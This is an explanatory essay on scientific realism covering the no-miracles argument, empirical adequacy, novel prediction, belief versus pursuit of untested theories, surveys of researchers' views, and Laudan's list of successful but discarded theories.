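# Empirical success and truth in scientific realism, including theories that cannot yet be tested

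## Scientific realism, empirical success and untested predictions

Scientific realism is the view that our best-supported scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their accounts of things nobody can observe, such as electrons, fields and the first moments of the universe. Its critics, called antirealists, agree that science lets us predict and control a great deal, but most of them doubt that this success gives us reason to believe in the unobservable things that theories describe.

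The dispute is about as old as modern science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Cardinal Bellarmine treated Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful tool for calculating what observers see in the sky, while Galileo held that the planets really orbit the sun. Late in the nineteenth century, many physicists came to doubt that atoms existed. Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, later persuaded most of them that atoms were real.

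Realists usually argue from theories that have passed many tests. But some physicists are now also confident in hypotheses that nobody can yet test. If empirical success is what entitles us to believe a theory, it is not obvious what could entitle anyone to believe these hypotheses.

### What realists believe

Anjan Chakravartty, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, divides the view into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world the sciences investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic commitment is that we should read theories literally, so that "there are electrons" is true if and only if electrons exist. For some early twentieth-century philosophers, by contrast, "electron" might mean something like a white streak in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The third commitment,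 about knowledge, is that we have good reason to believe our best theories, read literally, about both the observable and the unobservable.

Realists generally reserve belief for the "best" theories, meaning those that have survived serious testing and were not devised merely to fit known facts. They also admit that any of these theories could turn out to be badly mistaken.

One can accept the first two commitments without accepting the third. Reading science literally does not by itself make someone a realist (Chakravartty and van Fraassen, 2018, *What is Scientific Realism?*). Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, for example, treats claims about electrons as true or false but leaves open which they are.

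### Truth, reference and empirical adequacy

The early history of viruses helps to distinguish several ideas that people often confuse in ordinary talk. In the 1890s the Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through a porcelain filter fine enough to hold back bacteria. The filtered sap still infected healthy plants. Beijerinck concluded that the agent was a *contagium vivum fluidum*, a contagious living fluid, and called it a virus for short. Viruses are not fluids, as *From Contagium vivum fluidum to Riboviria* (Zerbini and Kitajima, 2022) points out. At about the same time as Beijerinck's work, Friedrich Loeffler and Paul Frosch found that the agent of foot-and-mouth disease passed through the same sort of filter but not through a finer one, and inferred that it consisted of particles. Electron microscopes produced the first pictures of virus particles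 some four decades later.

Reference is the relation between a term and the real thing it picks out. Beijerinck's word "virus" referred to something real even though his description of it was wrong. Hilary Putnam explained how this can happen. People introduce a term for whatever is of the same kind as a sample, or for whatever causes some effect, and later speakers use the term to refer to the same thing. English speakers in 1740 were therefore talking about H2O when they said "water", though none of them knew modern chemistry. On this account, successful reference is a modest achievement, since a term can refer to something real even when much of the surrounding theory is false.

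A theory is approximately true if it is close to the truth in the relevant respects without being exactly true. Loeffler and Frosch were closer than Beijerinck. The chemist Wendell Stanley got closer still in 1935, when he purified the tobacco virus into crystals, which he took to be pure protein. Other researchers soon found that it also contained ribonucleic acid (RNA). In *Getting Hold of the Tobamovirus Particle*, Wendlandt, Britz and colleagues (2024) date a consistent picture of the structure, a helix of protein with RNA inside, to the late 1950s. Stanley was nearly right about the particle's composition, which is mostly protein, but quite wrong about what makes it infectious, which is the RNA. Whether his account was approximately true therefore depends on whether the question is about composition or infectivity.

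Such judgements have proved hard to replace with a formula. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than a rival if it has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false consequences and all of the rival's true ones. David Miller and Pavel Tichý proved in 1974 that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. If a false theory has a true consequence that its rival lacks, joining that consequence by "and" to one of the theory's false consequences produces a false consequence that the rival also lacks. Many realists use a less formal standard, by which an older theory was approximately true if its successor reproduces it under the conditions where it worked, as relativity reproduces classical mechanics at low speeds.

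Empirical adequacy is a weaker standard than truth. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, whether or not the rest of it is true. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can perceive with their unaided senses, so on his usage we observe the image a microscope produces but not the thing it magnifies. The standard is still demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that it covers all actual observable events, including those that nobody ever observes. Beijerinck's idea of a living fluid fitted everything he had seen. But a fluid should pass through a fine filter as well as a coarse one, and the foot-and-mouth agent did not pass through the fine one, so a fluid theory of that disease was never empirically adequate. A theory on which there are no virus particles, but plants sicken and microscope screens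 light up exactly as if there were, would be empirically adequate but false.

### What counts as empirical success

A theory's empirical success is its record of correct predictions, some of which are worth more than others. Fitting facts that are already known is the easiest kind of success and the least valuable. For example, chemists once held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. When some things were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This change made the theory fit the facts, but no other evidence supported it.

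A novel prediction is a prediction of a result that the theory's builders did not use in constructing it, even if the result was already known. Philosophers once required that the result be unknown beforehand. Douglas and Magnus (2013) describe in *State of the field* how philosophers dropped this requirement, partly because it fitted the history of science poorly. The usual example is a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about and Newton's theory did not readily explain. On the standard account, Einstein did not use this fact in building general relativity, but the theory predicted it. Other predictions are novel on either definition. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition at the French Academy. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round obstacle, which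 he thought absurd. LSE's *Scientific Realism* recounts that the spot appeared when the Academy had the experiment done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that gives one reason why it matters whether scientists predicted the data or built a theory to fit them. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 come out right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about the hundredth toss. The chance of calling 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)^99, or about one in 6 × 10^29, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method.

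John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that prediction has special force of its own, and fitted data can clearly support a claim. If a teacher computes a class's average score from the students' results, those results support the statement of the average. John Worrall's account explains both how fitted data can support a claim and why successful prediction can still matter. The wave theory of light does not by itself fix the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the completed theory, which is the wave theory with this wavelength added, only for someone who already has reason to think that light is a wave. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that success supports the wave theory itself.

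Precision also matters because a false theory is less likely to get a precise prediction right than a vague one. General relativity predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and British astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919. A theory that predicted only "some bending" could have passed with almost any measurement.

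### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem puts these comparisons into numbers. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up, divided by the probability that the evidence turns up whether the hypothesis is true or false. P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, often called the prior.

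Chakravartty gives the example of a medical test that never misses the disease but wrongly gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If 1% of people have the disease, then out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and all of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. A person with a positive result therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of being ill, or about 9%. If half the population had the disease, that chance would be 91%.

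For theories, truth corresponds to having the disease and success to testing positive. The base rate is the share of true theories among all those under consideration, successful or not. Nobody knows this number, and that is a problem for the no-miracles argument, which holds that science's success would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Demanding tests help because they lower the rate of false positives. If only one healthy person in 1,000 tested positive, a positive result would mean a 91% chance of illness even if only 1% of people had the disease. An untested theory has no result to enter into the formula, so any estimate of its probability rests entirely on its prior.

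### Three ways of being untested

Some hypotheses are unobserved consequences of theories that have passed many tests. A well-known example is Hawking radiation, the faint glow that Stephen Hawking derived for black holes from quantum theory and general relativity. A consequence is at least as probable as the combined assumptions it follows from, so it inherits their support. But those assumptions include more than the tested theories. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, observed that a hypothesis in physics yields no predictions without auxiliary assumptions. One of these may be that a tested theory still holds far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

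A new theory may instead build on tested ones and have no distinctive tests of its own. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, is the usual example. Such a theory has to reproduce the successes of the physics it builds on, and failing to do so would refute it. But the inequality is now reversed, because a theory that implies the old results can be no more probable than they are. It may be much less probable, since a rival could imply the same results and add something quite different. For example, the helium lines in sunlight confirm the first half of the statement "the sun contains helium and string theory is true" without supporting the second.

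In other cases a theory makes a definite prediction of its own, but the instrument needed to test it does not yet exist. Loeffler and Frosch had indirect evidence for their particles, but nobody could photograph one before the electron microscope. A hypothesis can be untested in more than one of these ways. Hawking radiation, for example, follows from established physics and is also too faint for present instruments to detect from known black holes.

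A hypothesis that cannot be tested now, because of our instruments, budgets or place in the universe, may or may not become testable later. A hypothesis is untestable in principle if no possible observation would favour it over some rival. Henri Poincaré used the geometry of space as an example. Suppose surveyors measure the angles of a triangle between three mountaintops and find that they add up to exactly 180 degrees. Flat space explains the result if light travels in straight lines, but curved space explains it equally well if some force bends the light by the right amount. The assumed force can be adjusted to fit any later measurement. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where the available evidence fits more than one incompatible theory.

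When underdetermination comes only from missing data, a realist can wait for more, though Chakravartty adds that the promise of future belief loses value if decisive evidence is unlikely to arrive. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin have argued that new instruments and background knowledge keep changing what counts as data, so we should be slow to declare a question permanently closed. If a hypothesis can be tested in principle but the experiment needs a machine that nobody will ever build, we have hardly more reason to believe it now than if it were untestable.

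The logical positivists, who dominated philosophy of science between the world wars, held that a sentence's meaning is the method of verifying it, so a claim that nobody could check even in principle was meaningless. Realists read theories literally and need not accept this. They regard an untestable claim as true or false, though it remains an open question whether anyone could have grounds for believing it.

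### Belief and pursuit

Scientists can have good reason to work on a theory that they have no good reason to believe. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces the modern form of this distinction, between pursuing a theory and accepting it, to a 1977 book by Laudan. For Laudan, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means developing it, applying it and looking for ways to test it. If scientists pursued only theories they already accepted, they would never gather the evidence that new theories need.

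Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was worth investigating even when most research still favoured stomach acid as the cause. John Dalton's atomic theory faced serious problems, and the rival theory of chemical affinities had a century of support. But Dalton's theory implied that substances combine in fixed proportions, which gave chemists a programme of measurements to carry out.

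Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, adopt a definition from Peter Achinstein on which pursuing a hypothesis does not include believing it, or even thinking it probable. The decision to pursue it depends on the likely gain in knowledge weighed against the cost. For example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the search for the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, whether they found it or ruled it out, so a physicist who doubted that it existed could still support the search. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) applies the same distinction to cosmic inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe expanded extremely fast for a tiny fraction of a second, and assesses whether it deserves further work separately from whether the evidence warrants accepting it.

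Acceptance, in van Fraassen's sense, is between belief and pursuit. Someone who accepts a theory commits to working within it and believes that it is empirically adequate, a belief that already goes well beyond the available data. A physicist who spends a career on an untested theory may hold any of these attitudes, so the number of people working on a theory is poor evidence of how many believe it. Duerr and Fischer also deny that a theory's promise is a kind of confirmation. They contrast their view with that of Richard Dawid, a philosopher of physics who argues that observations about the research process can make an untested theory more probable.

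## The argument that success would be a miracle without truth

The best-known reason for believing a theory, and not merely pursuing it, is that its predictions keep coming true. Hilary Putnam gave this argument its usual form in a 1975 essay on mathematical truth, writing that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle. He took realism to mean that the theories of a mature science are typically approximately true, that their terms typically refer, and that scientists with different theories can still be talking about the same thing. He regarded these claims as part of the only scientific explanation of why science succeeds.

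Alan Musgrave, a realist, has traced the argument back at least to Christopher Clavius, a sixteenth-century astronomer who used it to defend the Earth-centred system. In 1963 the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that if there were no electrons, it would be a cosmic coincidence that laboratory instruments behave exactly as if there were.

### The argument in steps

Frost-Arnold (2010), in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

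1. Mature scientific theories are empirically successful.
2. The best explanation of their success is that they are approximately true.
3. Therefore, mature scientific theories are approximately true.

The step from the two premises to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. People reason like this every day. In Bas van Fraassen's example, someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, finds the cheese gone, and concludes that there is a mouse in the house. Such an inference can have true premises and a false conclusion. If truth were the only possible explanation of success, and everything had an explanation, the conclusion would follow deductively. But Alai points out in *Bayesian “No Miracle Argument” and the Priors of Truth* that this stronger premise is not true without several qualifications.

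The word "mature" also needs care, because the first premise is empty if "mature" just means "successful". Frost-Arnold suggests pointing to examples, such as general relativity and evolutionary biology, and counting as mature whatever resembles them in the relevant ways.

Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, rebuilds the argument so that it is deductively valid. His version concerns a single theory, and its conclusion is about what we may reasonably believe:

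1. It is reasonable to believe, tentatively, that the best available explanation of any fact is true.
2. All of a certain theory's observable predictions are correct.
3. The truth of the theory explains this fact, and no available rival explanation does so as well.
4. Therefore, it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true.

Inference to the best explanation is now an explicit first premise, which a critic can reject. Musgrave defends it by arguing that a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Someone who hears scratching and concludes that there is a mouse was not foolish if the noise turns out to come from a loose pipe. Devitt (2020), in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism*, adds that the best explanation must also be a good one, and that we should suspend judgement when all available explanations are poor.

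Musgrave also limits the argument to novel predictions. If a scientist draws a straight line through two measurements, it is no surprise that the line fits both. Musgrave thinks that only novel success needs explaining, and that some of it may be luck.

He further holds that a theory's truth can explain only complete success, since a theory with any false predictions is itself false. He explains partial success by saying that part of the theory is true. "All swans are white" is false because Australia has black swans, but it works well for European birdwatchers because the swans they see are white. Few past theories, if any, were right about everything observable, so the success of most, perhaps all, of them has to be explained by partial truth. The main challenge to this explanation is Larry Laudan's list of successful theories that scientists later discarded.

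Richard Boyd starts instead from the reliability of scientific method. Scientists use accepted theories to design instruments, to decide what an experiment must control for and to judge which new hypotheses deserve a test. For example, the electron microscopes that produced the first pictures of viruses depended on physicists' account of how magnetic fields bend beams of electrons. If such background theories were badly wrong, methods based on them should often fail. But these methods keep producing theories that predict well, and Boyd argues that the approximate truth of the background theories is the only scientifically plausible explanation. An antirealist can answer that the microscope's designers only needed equations that correctly predicted the image on the screen.

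### Science as a whole, or one theory at a time

Putnam and Boyd apply the argument to science in general, as does Stathis Psillos in one of the fullest defences of realism. On his account, scientists infer particular theories from the evidence, and philosophers then infer that this practice usually leads to approximate truth, because that best explains why its predictions are so reliable. The local form of the argument concerns one theory and perhaps one prediction. For example, the best explanation for why Fresnel's wave theory correctly predicted the bright spot was that light really behaves as a wave.

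The global conclusion is harder to defend. Frost-Arnold considers joining all accepted theories into one statement and calling it approximately true. The statement would include quantum mechanics and general relativity, which may contradict each other, and he would sooner give up realism than accept that a contradiction can be close to the truth. Some critics add that the global argument ignores the base rate of true theories. Devitt is not persuaded by that criticism, but he thinks the global argument has no strength beyond what it gets from arguments for particular theories. He compares the realist to an author who believes every sentence in her book but still apologises in the preface for the errors it probably contains.

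Devitt prefers what he calls the basic argument for realism, which does not mention the success of theories. Defenders of the no-miracles argument explain why the predictions of virus theory come true by saying that viruses exist, whereas Devitt explains why people have certain symptoms by saying that a cold virus has infected them. The arguments differ because a theory can predict things without explaining them. For example, the claim that everything observable is as if there were viruses makes the same predictions as virus theory but does not explain why anyone falls ill.

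His main complaint about the no-miracles argument is that it assumes what it should prove. Something unobservable presumably explains why a theory succeeds, but it may be something that the theory omits or describes wrongly and that only a later theory will identify. We need independent grounds for thinking that the present theory is true, and if we had them, we would not need the no-miracles argument.

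Devitt finds these grounds in scientists' own arguments, such as Jean Perrin's case for molecules. Perrin compared more than a dozen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as Brownian motion, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet their results agreed closely. This agreement would be hard to explain if molecules did not exist.

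This argument is much more specific than Putnam's, and more convincing. Still, a critic can make Devitt's complaint about his own proposal, since the true explanation of an illness may also be one nobody has thought of yet. Devitt accepts that realists must still answer the familiar objections, and thinks the basic argument is the one they should defend.

The no-miracles argument does not support a theory with no successful predictions, because there is no success to explain. Devitt limits realism to thoroughly tested theories, so on his view the basic argument does not support such a theory either, even if the theory explains facts that everyone already knows. He notes that scientists themselves suspend judgement on speculations at the frontiers of their fields.

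### From truth to reference

"A virus causes measles" cannot be true unless there are viruses. Anyone who infers a theory's truth from its success can therefore infer that its terms refer to real things. The terms must also keep referring to the same things when scientists change their minds about what those things are like.

Putnam and Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference, which underlies Putnam's account of "water", allows for this. If "electron" refers to whatever causes certain effects, such as the rays in a cathode-ray tube, then Niels Bohr was talking about the same particles as physicists today, although in 1913 he wrongly described them as circling the atomic nucleus in fixed orbits.

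The difficulty is that almost every effect has some cause. Around 1900 the biologist Hans Driesch found that if he halved a sea urchin embryo early enough, each half grew into a complete but smaller urchin. He reasoned that no machine could do that, so something non-physical, which he called an entelechy, must direct the embryo's development. If "entelechy" refers to whatever causes embryos to develop in this way, then it refers to the genes and chemical signals that biologists now study, and Driesch was right that entelechies exist. By such a generous standard, almost every past theory would count as having been about something real.

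Psillos and others therefore also require the cause to have the core properties that were supposed to enable it to produce the effect. Driesch's term then fails to refer, because genes are physical. But this requirement makes reference depend on the truth of part of the theory, and people can disagree about which part is the core.

Musgrave doubts that reference is worth much without truth. Someone who believes in hobgoblins, but has no beliefs about what they are like or what they do, believes next to nothing. Reference by itself also doesn't explain success, since a description can refer to George Bush, get almost everything about him wrong and be useless for predicting what he will do.

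### Whether the argument is circular

Van Fraassen, Laudan and Arthur Fine doubt that a theory's explanatory power is a reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes. Realists who defend inference from explanatory power by inferring the best explanation of success seem to assume the point in dispute. Psillos replies that the argument uses this rule of inference but does not take the rule's reliability as a premise. Any defence of a basic rule has to use that rule. Nobody can defend deductive logic, for example, without making deductions. The reply shows that realists are consistent, but it does not help someone who does not already trust the rule. A believer in crystal balls could defend them in a similar way, by asking one whether it was reliable.

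Realists also point out that their critics infer from missing cheese that there is a mouse, and ask why the same reasoning should fail for electrons. Van Fraassen answers that a mouse is observable, so if everything observable is as if there were a mouse in the house, then there is one. The example therefore cannot show whether people infer that a hypothesis is true or only that it is empirically adequate.

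Van Fraassen also questions whether we must explain every regularity. As Lyons (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Scientific Realism*, the deeper regularities that realists use to explain the observable ones would themselves need explaining, and so on without end. If realists may leave the behavior of electrons unexplained, van Fraassen may do the same with the regularities we observe. Smart's work suggests an answer. A few laws about particles account for many untidy facts, which is progress even if nobody can explain the laws.

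### Whether realism predicts anything

Many realists present realism as a scientific hypothesis and hold that philosophers should use only scientific methods. Frost-Arnold argues that the no-miracles argument fails by this standard, because scientists usually reject an explanation that neither makes new predictions nor connects facts that had seemed unrelated. For example, Driesch's critics complained that his entelechies led to no new testable claims, and he agreed. Molière's comic doctor makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

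Frost-Arnold puts realism in this category. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged matter, makes many predictions, and adding "this theory is approximately true" produces no new ones. A realist might say that realism predicts further success when scientists extend their theories to new areas. Frost-Arnold compares this to the doctor counting each new sleepy patient as evidence for the dormitive virtue, when the patient is only further evidence that opium makes people sleepy.

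Another reply is that if realism is correct, scientists should rarely replace a successful theory with a radically different one. This does not strictly follow, because even if most successful theories are approximately true and scientists keep most approximately true theories, the successful ones could be among the few they drop. Scientists also prefer small changes to large ones, so an antirealist would expect radical changes to be rare too.

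The opium comparison does not fit particular theories, because the claim that light is a wave has far more content than the claim that the wave theory predicts well. But the general thesis that successful theories are true lacks that extra content. Frost-Arnold grants that his objection does not affect inferences to particular theories, and Devitt says the same of his basic argument.

### Survival of the successful

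Van Fraassen proposed explaining the success of scientific theories without appealing to their truth. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. If 1,024 people each guess at random whether a share price will rise or fall on each of ten days, on average one of them will be right every time. Someone who met only that person might suspect that they understood markets deeply, but the number of guessers is enough to explain the record.

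Musgrave objects that this explains why all our current theories are successful without explaining why any particular one is. Peter Lipton gave the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why every member has red hair, but an individual member has red hair because of his genes. Van Fraassen conceded this limit when he introduced his explanation. An antirealist can still deny that each theory's success needs its own explanation.

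Musgrave's other objection, about novel predictions, is harder to answer. The lucky guesser has only an even chance of being right on the eleventh day. If she is right on every day from 11 to 20, the elimination of the other guessers does not explain her new success, because the chance of ten more correct guesses by luck is again 1 in 1,024.

For this purpose it does matter when scientists learned of a result. If physicists adopted general relativity partly because it gave the correct orbit for Mercury, selection can account for that success, even though Einstein did not use the orbit to build the theory. Selection cannot account for the theory's success with gravitational waves, which detectors first registered in 2015, long after physicists had adopted the theory. K. Brad Wray tried to revive the selection explanation in 2018. Lyons thinks the attempt fails, and notes that Wray at one point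 calls the novel success of false theories mysterious.

Lyons also questions whether truth explains success as well as realists suppose. Duhem observed that a theory yields predictions only with auxiliary assumptions. A true theory can therefore give false predictions when scientists combine it with false assumptions, so a theory's truth can be at most part of the explanation of its success.

### Accepting theories without believing them

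Van Fraassen's constructive empiricists hold that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, and when they accept a theory, they believe only that it is empirically adequate. They can use the theory of electrons exactly as a realist does without deciding whether electrons exist.

Musgrave argues that an antirealist cannot infer from a theory's being the best explanation only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything observable is as if the theory were true. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it were raining" does not. In the same way, he argues, "everything observable is as if this theory were true" explains nothing, so it cannot be the best explanation of anything.

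Musgrave raises a similar objection against Kyle Stanford, another critic of realism, who suggested in 2000 that a false theory succeeds because its predictions match those of the true theory, whatever it is. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy correctly predicts when the outer planets will seem to move backwards, because it gives each of them an extra circular motion with a period of one year. According to Musgrave, this works because the Earth takes a year to go round the sun and overtakes those planets on the way. This explanation depends on what Copernicus's theory claims about the Earth. Saying that some true theory makes the same predictions only repeats that Ptolemy's predictions are correct.

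These are good points about explanation, but they do not show that we should believe the explanations. A true theory must also be empirically adequate, so a theory can't be more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate, and the constructive empiricist takes less risk than the realist. No observation could favour the realist either, because both expect to observe the same things. Musgrave admits this, but replies that explanatory merit can justify a belief when the evidence cannot. His example is Philip Gosse, who proposed in the nineteenth century that God had created the world a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No geological evidence could refute Gosse, yet his contemporaries were right to dismiss him. But Gosse offered a rival to the usual account, whereas a constructive empiricist only declines to believe part of it.

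Constructive empiricists also take a risk, since believing that a theory is empirically adequate goes well beyond what scientists have tested. Realists can fairly ask why this belief is acceptable when belief in the theory's claims about unobservable things is not. Van Fraassen can answer that later observations may show that a theory is not empirically adequate, whereas no observation could show that an empirically adequate theory is false.

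### What researchers think

James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén surveyed 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science between November 2016 and July 2017. As Beebe and Dellsén (2020), in *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, describe, the respondents rated fourteen statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One was a short version of the no-miracles argument, that the best explanation of our best theories' success is that they accurately depict an underlying reality. Another was a version of the pessimistic meta-induction, that the many mistaken theories of the past should make us sceptical about current ones. The average ratings were:

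| Field | Success is best explained by accuracy | Past mistakes should make us sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Biology | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Economics | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Sociology | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Psychology | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Anthropology | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| History and philosophy of science | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The overall average for the no-miracles statement was 5.2, a little above "slightly agree". These figures measure how strongly respondents agreed, not the share of researchers who accept the argument. In every field, respondents also tended to agree that scientists can do their daily work without believing their theories are literally correct, which is close to van Fraassen's view of acceptance.

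Beebe and Dellsén (2025) later analysed the same data in *The Centrality of Progressive Realism to the Scientific Realism Debate* and found that 68% of scientists agreed with the sceptical statement about past mistakes. Of these scientists, 76% also gave realist answers to at least three of five other statements, one of which was the no-miracles statement. Among historians and philosophers of science, 68% also agreed with the sceptical statement, but only 54% of those gave mostly realist answers. Beebe and Dellsén suggest that many scientists may believe some parts of their theories and not others, though they acknowledge that some respondents may have been inconsistent.

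Other surveys have found a similar divide between scientists and philosophers. *Physicists' views on scientific realism* (Henne et al., 2024) surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers and found that the physicists were more realist than the philosophers of science. The respondents in all these surveys chose to take part, and their opinions cannot settle whether the argument is sound. Scientists know the evidence in their own fields better than most philosophers do, but the no-miracles statement was about science in general.

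In a follow-up survey, *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026) asked 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists more directly about unobservable things. On the whole, these scientists leaned towards realism, and the ideas behind the no-miracles argument were again central to how they thought about it. Yet scientists in the fields with the most realist answers overall were also the most sceptical about the unobservable entities in their own theories.

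## The argument from successful theories that were discarded

The main objection to the no-miracles argument is that scientists have discarded many theories that once predicted well. A critic can ask why today's theories should fare any better.

Parisian intellectuals argued about this in the 1890s, in what became a dispute over the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy, in an essay that appeared in French in 1893, expected later generations to regard some of the science of his day much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. In 1895 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt because it had not kept its promises. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that in 1823 two researchers had called it almost certain that nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood, yet forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia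 of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts, Richet also conceded that science describes phenomena and had never promised to reveal the hidden nature of things, a concession the chemist Marcelin Berthelot repeated.

Some physicists wanted to keep a theory's equations and drop its hypotheses about atoms, because such hypotheses never seemed to last. Ludwig Boltzmann objected that equations do not always last either. The dispute died down after Perrin and others persuaded most physicists that atoms exist.

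Putnam revived the worry in the 1970s as a danger that realists had to avoid. If no theoretical term that scientists used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then probably none of today's terms do either. He called this inference a disastrous "meta-induction", an induction about theories themselves. He responded with the causal theory of reference, which lets a term keep referring to the same thing when theories change.

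In 1976, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a "principle of no privilege", which holds that our own theories are as open to radical change as past theories were. She argued that successive theories give conflicting accounts of what the world is made of, so they cannot all be true, and since none deserves special treatment, all of them are false. The conflict alone shows only that at most one of the theories is true, and that one could be the latest. Hesse's conclusion therefore depends on the principle of no privilege, which she based on an induction from the history of science.

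W. H. Newton-Smith, a realist, accepted in 1981 that scientists would probably find any theory to be false within about 200 years. He replied that theories can still get closer to the truth, and that this explains why their predictions improve. To answer him, a critic needs theories that predicted well but were not close to the truth.

### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out to supply them. His target was a composite of the views of Putnam, Boyd and Newton-Smith, which he broke into five claims:

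1. Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones about the same subject.
2. The terms of these theories refer to real things.
3. Later theories preserve the relations and entities of earlier ones, so that an earlier theory becomes a limiting case, which holds under special conditions.
4. New theories explain why their predecessors succeeded, as far as they did.
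5. The first four claims best explain why science succeeds, so its success confirms them.

Realists presented these as empirical claims, and Laudan proposed to test them as such. He deliberately used a loose standard of success, under which a theory is successful if it has explained a variety of things, has led to confirmed predictions and has broad scope. He thought a stricter standard would hurt realists, because much of science would no longer count as successful, and they want to explain why science in general works.

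Laudan began by arguing that theories about real things are often unsuccessful. Atoms exist, but the atomic chemistry of the eighteenth century was so unsuccessful that most chemists abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was also unsuccessful for about thirty years, even though they do move.

Laudan then argued that theories about things that don't exist are often successful. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists explained the attraction between opposite charges with an electrical fluid, and the conduction of heat with a fluid called caloric. They explained reflection and refraction with an ether, the medium they thought light waves travelled through. Fresnel's bright spot was a success for an ether theory. Laudan judged these theories more successful than the atomic theories of the same period.

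Laudan argued that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no genetic theory would be close to the truth, however well it predicted. He then listed twelve successful theories whose central terms, by present standards, do not refer: the vibratory theory of heat, the effluvial theory of static electricity, a geological theory that included a worldwide flood, and theories of the optical ether, the electromagnetic ether, caloric, phlogiston, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, circular inertia, the four humours of medicine, vital forces in physiology, and spontaneous generation. He also guessed, without a count, that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we think refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms mostly do not.

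Some of the discarded theories are much better examples than others. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal is a calx (the powder left when a metal burns) combined with phlogiston. Joseph Priestley took "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, to be phlogiston, so he predicted that heating a calx in it would produce metal, and it did. Chemists now say the metal forms because the hydrogen removes oxygen from the calx.

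Newton's calculated speed of sound was about a sixth too low, and the caloric theory helped to correct it. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that a sound wave squeezes the air and forces out caloric, releasing heat that makes the air push back harder. His calculation came much closer to the measured speed. The theory of the four humours, by contrast, let physicians explain almost any illness after the fact but made few predictions that could have failed.

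Some of Laudan's other examples are theories that were about real things but badly wrong. Until the 1960s, most geologists held that continents do not move sideways. Their theories were successful by Laudan's standard, and continents exist, but he doubted that anyone would call those theories nearly true.

Laudan also rejected the claim that old theories survive as limiting cases of new ones. Relativity reproduces some laws of classical physics at low speeds. But classical physicists also had laws about the density of the ether and its interaction with matter, and a theory without an ether cannot reproduce those laws under any conditions. A realist might reply that the claim applies only to mature sciences. Laudan answered that some realists define a mature science as one whose theories survive in this way, which makes the claim true by definition. The ether theories also belonged to mathematical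 physics, which Putnam considered mature.

### What the argument proves

Philosophers disagree about what these examples are meant to show. Most read Laudan as arguing that because most successful theories of the past were false, most successful theories of the present are probably false too. This generalisation is called the pessimistic meta-induction. If its premise is right and past theories are a fair sample, it gives us reason to doubt all our successful theories, including general relativity and the germ theory of disease. Its evidence is entirely historical, so the argument depends on how Laudan chose his examples.

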